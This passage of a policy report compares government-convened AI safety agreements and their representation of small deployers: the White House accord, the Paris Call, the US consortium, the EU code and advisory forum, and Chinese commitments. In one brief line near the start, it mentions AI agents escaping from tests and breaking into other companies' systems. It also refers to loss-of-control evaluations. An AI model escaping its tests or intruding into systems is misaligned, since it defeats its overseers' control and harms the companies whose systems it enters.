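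The accord offers deployers little directly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' promise to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". But the auditors report to each company's board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish audit results or tell customers about a failed audit. Deployers should still benefit if fewer agents escape from tests and break into other companies' systems.

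The accord may have made the developers feel safer about meeting each other. In the opinion article *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Mackenzie Austin describes the official approval of their regular meetings as something like a soft antitrust waiver. It would be unreliable, since customers can still sue. The day after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended, also revealed an investigation into several signatories. Austin worries that the administration can approve the coordination it likes and threaten to punish the rest.

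The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July 2023 and similar promises from eight more, including Cohere and Stability AI, that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Smaller developers joined in the second round, but the first seven companies had already settled most of the terms.

### The Paris Call

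France held a wider meeting in November 2026. About 50 people joined, many by video, and it ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

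The Paris Call represents small developers better than the White House accord does, because its signatories include Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia, which are much smaller than OpenAI. But all four train their own models, and no bank, hospital or clinic-software firm was among the first signatories.

Developers promised in Paris to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have a way to shut them down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Deployers could then compare models without having to get answers from developers.

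The evaluations will focus on cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, so the repository probably won't show which model omits the fewest dosages. The signatories also agreed that everyone involved with AI should take responsibility according to their role, and governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Both provisions could give deployers duties, although no deployers were present to discuss what their role is.

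Ten companies signed, but executives from only seven attended, so at least three companies signed without an executive in the meeting. Six governments signed, but Britain, Japan and the United States did not, although Britain and Japan took part and the US Treasury secretary joined the meeting. The attendance list included no official EU representative, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a German news agency report, even though the EU already has binding rules on much of the same subject.

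The Paris Call has no deadlines or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its content but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The White House accord also lacks enforcement, although its dates make a missed promise easier to notice.

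### An American consortium with more than 200 members

The US government had tried a much broader format in February 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations around its new AI Safety Institute. Its members included companies that use AI as well as those that make it. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, also joined and offered the experience of its members that develop or adopt AI for schools, financial markets and government. A small firm with nobody to send could therefore contribute through an association.

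Members worked in groups on subjects such as testing models' capabilities and identifying AI-generated content. The consortium was meant to support the government's guidance, which in 2024 included a guide to managing the risks of generative AI and draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The government published these documents as its own, so 200 members did not have to agree on a text, but this also makes it hard to tell whether a small firm's comments changed anything.

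The consortium's purpose changed with the administration. In March 2025, Wired reported that a revised agreement sent to members dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills they were expected to contribute and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Frontier developers also dealt with the government directly. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their own testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, and in June 2026 OpenAI still listed developers' partnerships with the renamed center among the building blocks of a federal safety framework. Deployers whose only contact was the consortium had no such agreements.

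### A thousand participants in the EU's code of practice

The EU invited companies to help explain an existing law, the AI Act, which puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice details how to meet those duties. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the heated debate around the code.

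The AI Office issued an open call in July 2024 and admitted every eligible applicant, according to the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. Participants joined working groups on four topics and could comment during the meetings or in writing within two weeks. Spending two days on each of three drafts would cost a small firm $4,800 in staff time, far less than a year of weekly meetings.

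The AI Office chose thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. Participants did not vote on the code, so the drafters could adopt a good suggestion from one small firm even if every large company disliked it. But they had many submissions to read: 427 from an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Divided equally, the submissions on the first draft came to about 27 for each chair or vice-chair.

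The chairs also held separate workshops for model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that these gave large developers privileged access, while most other participants had to submit questions online and vote on which should be answered. The chairs had good reason to meet developers, who would have to follow the code and knew which measures were practical. But the meetings also let developers argue for lighter duties without anyone who depended on those duties there to reply.

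The code's transparency chapter still helps deployers. It requires a developer to give companies that build on its model any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days of a request. If the clinic-software firm sells in the EU, it could ask under this rule whether Fable 5.2 has known problems with badly formatted notes. The rule sets a deadline for the reply, which the firm would have struggled to negotiate alone, but it doesn't require Anthropic to investigate the 14 summaries with missing dosages.

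The code appeared in July 2025, just over nine months after the opening meeting. In September 2026 it had 21 full signatories, from Amazon and Google to small European developers such as Pleias, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, which should reduce paperwork and legal uncertainty. These benefits became more valuable in August 2026, when the AI Office began enforcing the rules.

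Deployers have signed other European commitments. According to EUbusiness, over 100 companies, including small firms, banks and healthcare companies, were the first to join the EU's AI Pact and pledged to start applying the AI Act early. About 190 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. That code covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. Deployers seem willing to sign when the rules apply to them, but signing gives them no say over what developers must do.

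### A taskforce for signatories and a forum for others

The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce where companies that signed the general-purpose AI code can discuss how to apply it. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members can comment on official guidance, and the taskforce may also consult outsiders. A deployer that doesn't provide a general-purpose model can't sign the code, so it can contribute only as an outsider.

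The AI Act gives deployers and civil society another place to be heard. Article 67 requires an advisory forum whose membership is balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests. The commercial members must also be balanced between small and medium-sized enterprises and other companies, according to the European Commission's official text. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, but can't block their decisions.

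The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. They serve two-year terms, which can be renewed once. The EU's cybersecurity agency, its fundamental rights agency and three standards organisations have permanent seats, according to the Commission.

Article 67 protects small firms but sets no number of seats for them, and it balances companies by size, not by their place in the supply chain. The EU generally counts an independent company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and stays within certain financial limits. A developer with 200 staff could therefore take one of the small firms' seats and argue against the clinic-software firm on liability. A fairer rule would also balance developers with deployers.

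Non-profits have complained about their own share. Only 36 of the forum's 174 members, about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profit, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by ECNL, a legal group that has a member on the forum. Academics also have seats and may not count as non-profits, so the shortfall is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, but a fifth is still far from an equal division.

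The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and members first met on 19 June 2026, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). By then, the Commission had worked on guidelines for high-risk systems and EU lawmakers had agreed to amend the Act. In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, published during the delay, the digital rights network EDRi argued that discussions were mainly reaching people with the knowledge and contacts to work in Brussels. It added that officials had tested the amendments mostly with industry representatives.

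Developers did not wait as long. Their taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The forum had first met four weeks earlier, and in early July its members had not yet settled their rules of procedure or chosen their co-chairs.

### Company commitments in China

China's government works through the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body that several government departments helped to create in 2017. A research institute under the industry ministry runs the alliance's daily work. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that the alliance had organised. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about risks.

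These commitments resemble those that a mostly Western group of developers made at the Seoul AI summit seven months earlier. They are voluntary, but the Chinese companies have strong reasons to take them seriously because the officials behind them also regulate the companies. These close ties to officials also make it hard for outsiders to know how far the 17 companies shaped the text. The alliance has many other members, but the commitments are about developing models, so smaller deployers again depend on what developers choose to promise.

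### Participants, force and speed

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Participants | Small firms | Force | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 6 companies | None signed | Voluntary | Signed at one meeting; first deadline three months later |
| Paris Call | 10 companies, 6 governments, 4 civil society groups | Four smaller developers | Voluntary | Under five months after talks at a G7 summit |
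| US consortium | More than 200 organisations | Could join or use an association | Advice to government | First guidance within months |
| EU code | Nearly 1,000 in drafting; 21 full signatories | Could comment; some small developers signed | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Just over nine months |
| EU advisory forum | 174 members and 5 permanent bodies | Balance required, but no quota | Advice to government | Nine months to choose members |
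| Chinese commitments | 17 companies | Mainly developers | Voluntary, with official backing | Seven months after the Seoul commitments |

Small groups signed quickly, but a large group doesn't have to be slow. The EU's chairs produced a long, detailed code in nine months with nearly 1,000 participants. They could work that fast because they didn't need the participants' agreement. The Commission took about as long to choose the forum's members. The six companies at the White House finished in a day, but their text was only a page or two long and left the standards for later.

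Companies can also choose which government's terms to accept. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three of the accord, the Paris Call and the full EU code. Google signed the accord and the code, while Meta and Nvidia signed only the accord. Nvidia may have had less reason to sign a code for model developers, but the code clearly covers Meta. The EU can still apply the AI Act to Meta, whereas France can do little about a company that ignores the Paris Call.

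### Political access

Critics argue that government-convened talks favour companies that already know the right officials. Their best recent example is from 4 August 2026, when the White House presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies with a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), only a handful of companies attended, and most of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the "trusted partners" with early access would be.

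Smaller and open-model developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Suppose a hospital tells the clinic-software firm to use only reviewed models. If the firm runs an open model on its own machines, it might have to switch, even if the model is safe, because open models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan also reports the opposite view, that the exclusion helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders by leaving them with fewer obstacles.

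The government has a fair reason to keep some of the framework secret, since a developer or an attacker could exploit the details of a national security test. This is a stronger reason to withhold the test questions than to withhold the list of invitees or the definition of a frontier model.

Defenders of government-convened talks can reply that private bodies also favour large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Firms join that committee through national delegations rather than by a minister's invitation, but they need staff to send. The Frontier Model Forum excludes small deployers more directly, through its admission criteria.

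The reply is right about private bodies, but not about a government that does the same. A small firm can often ignore a private club's guidance, but it may have to follow a rule that officials wrote with the club's members. Governments can also bind themselves in advance, as the EU did with Article 67. ECNL could cite that article when it complained about holding a fifth of the seats, while a developer left out of the August briefing had no comparable rule to cite.
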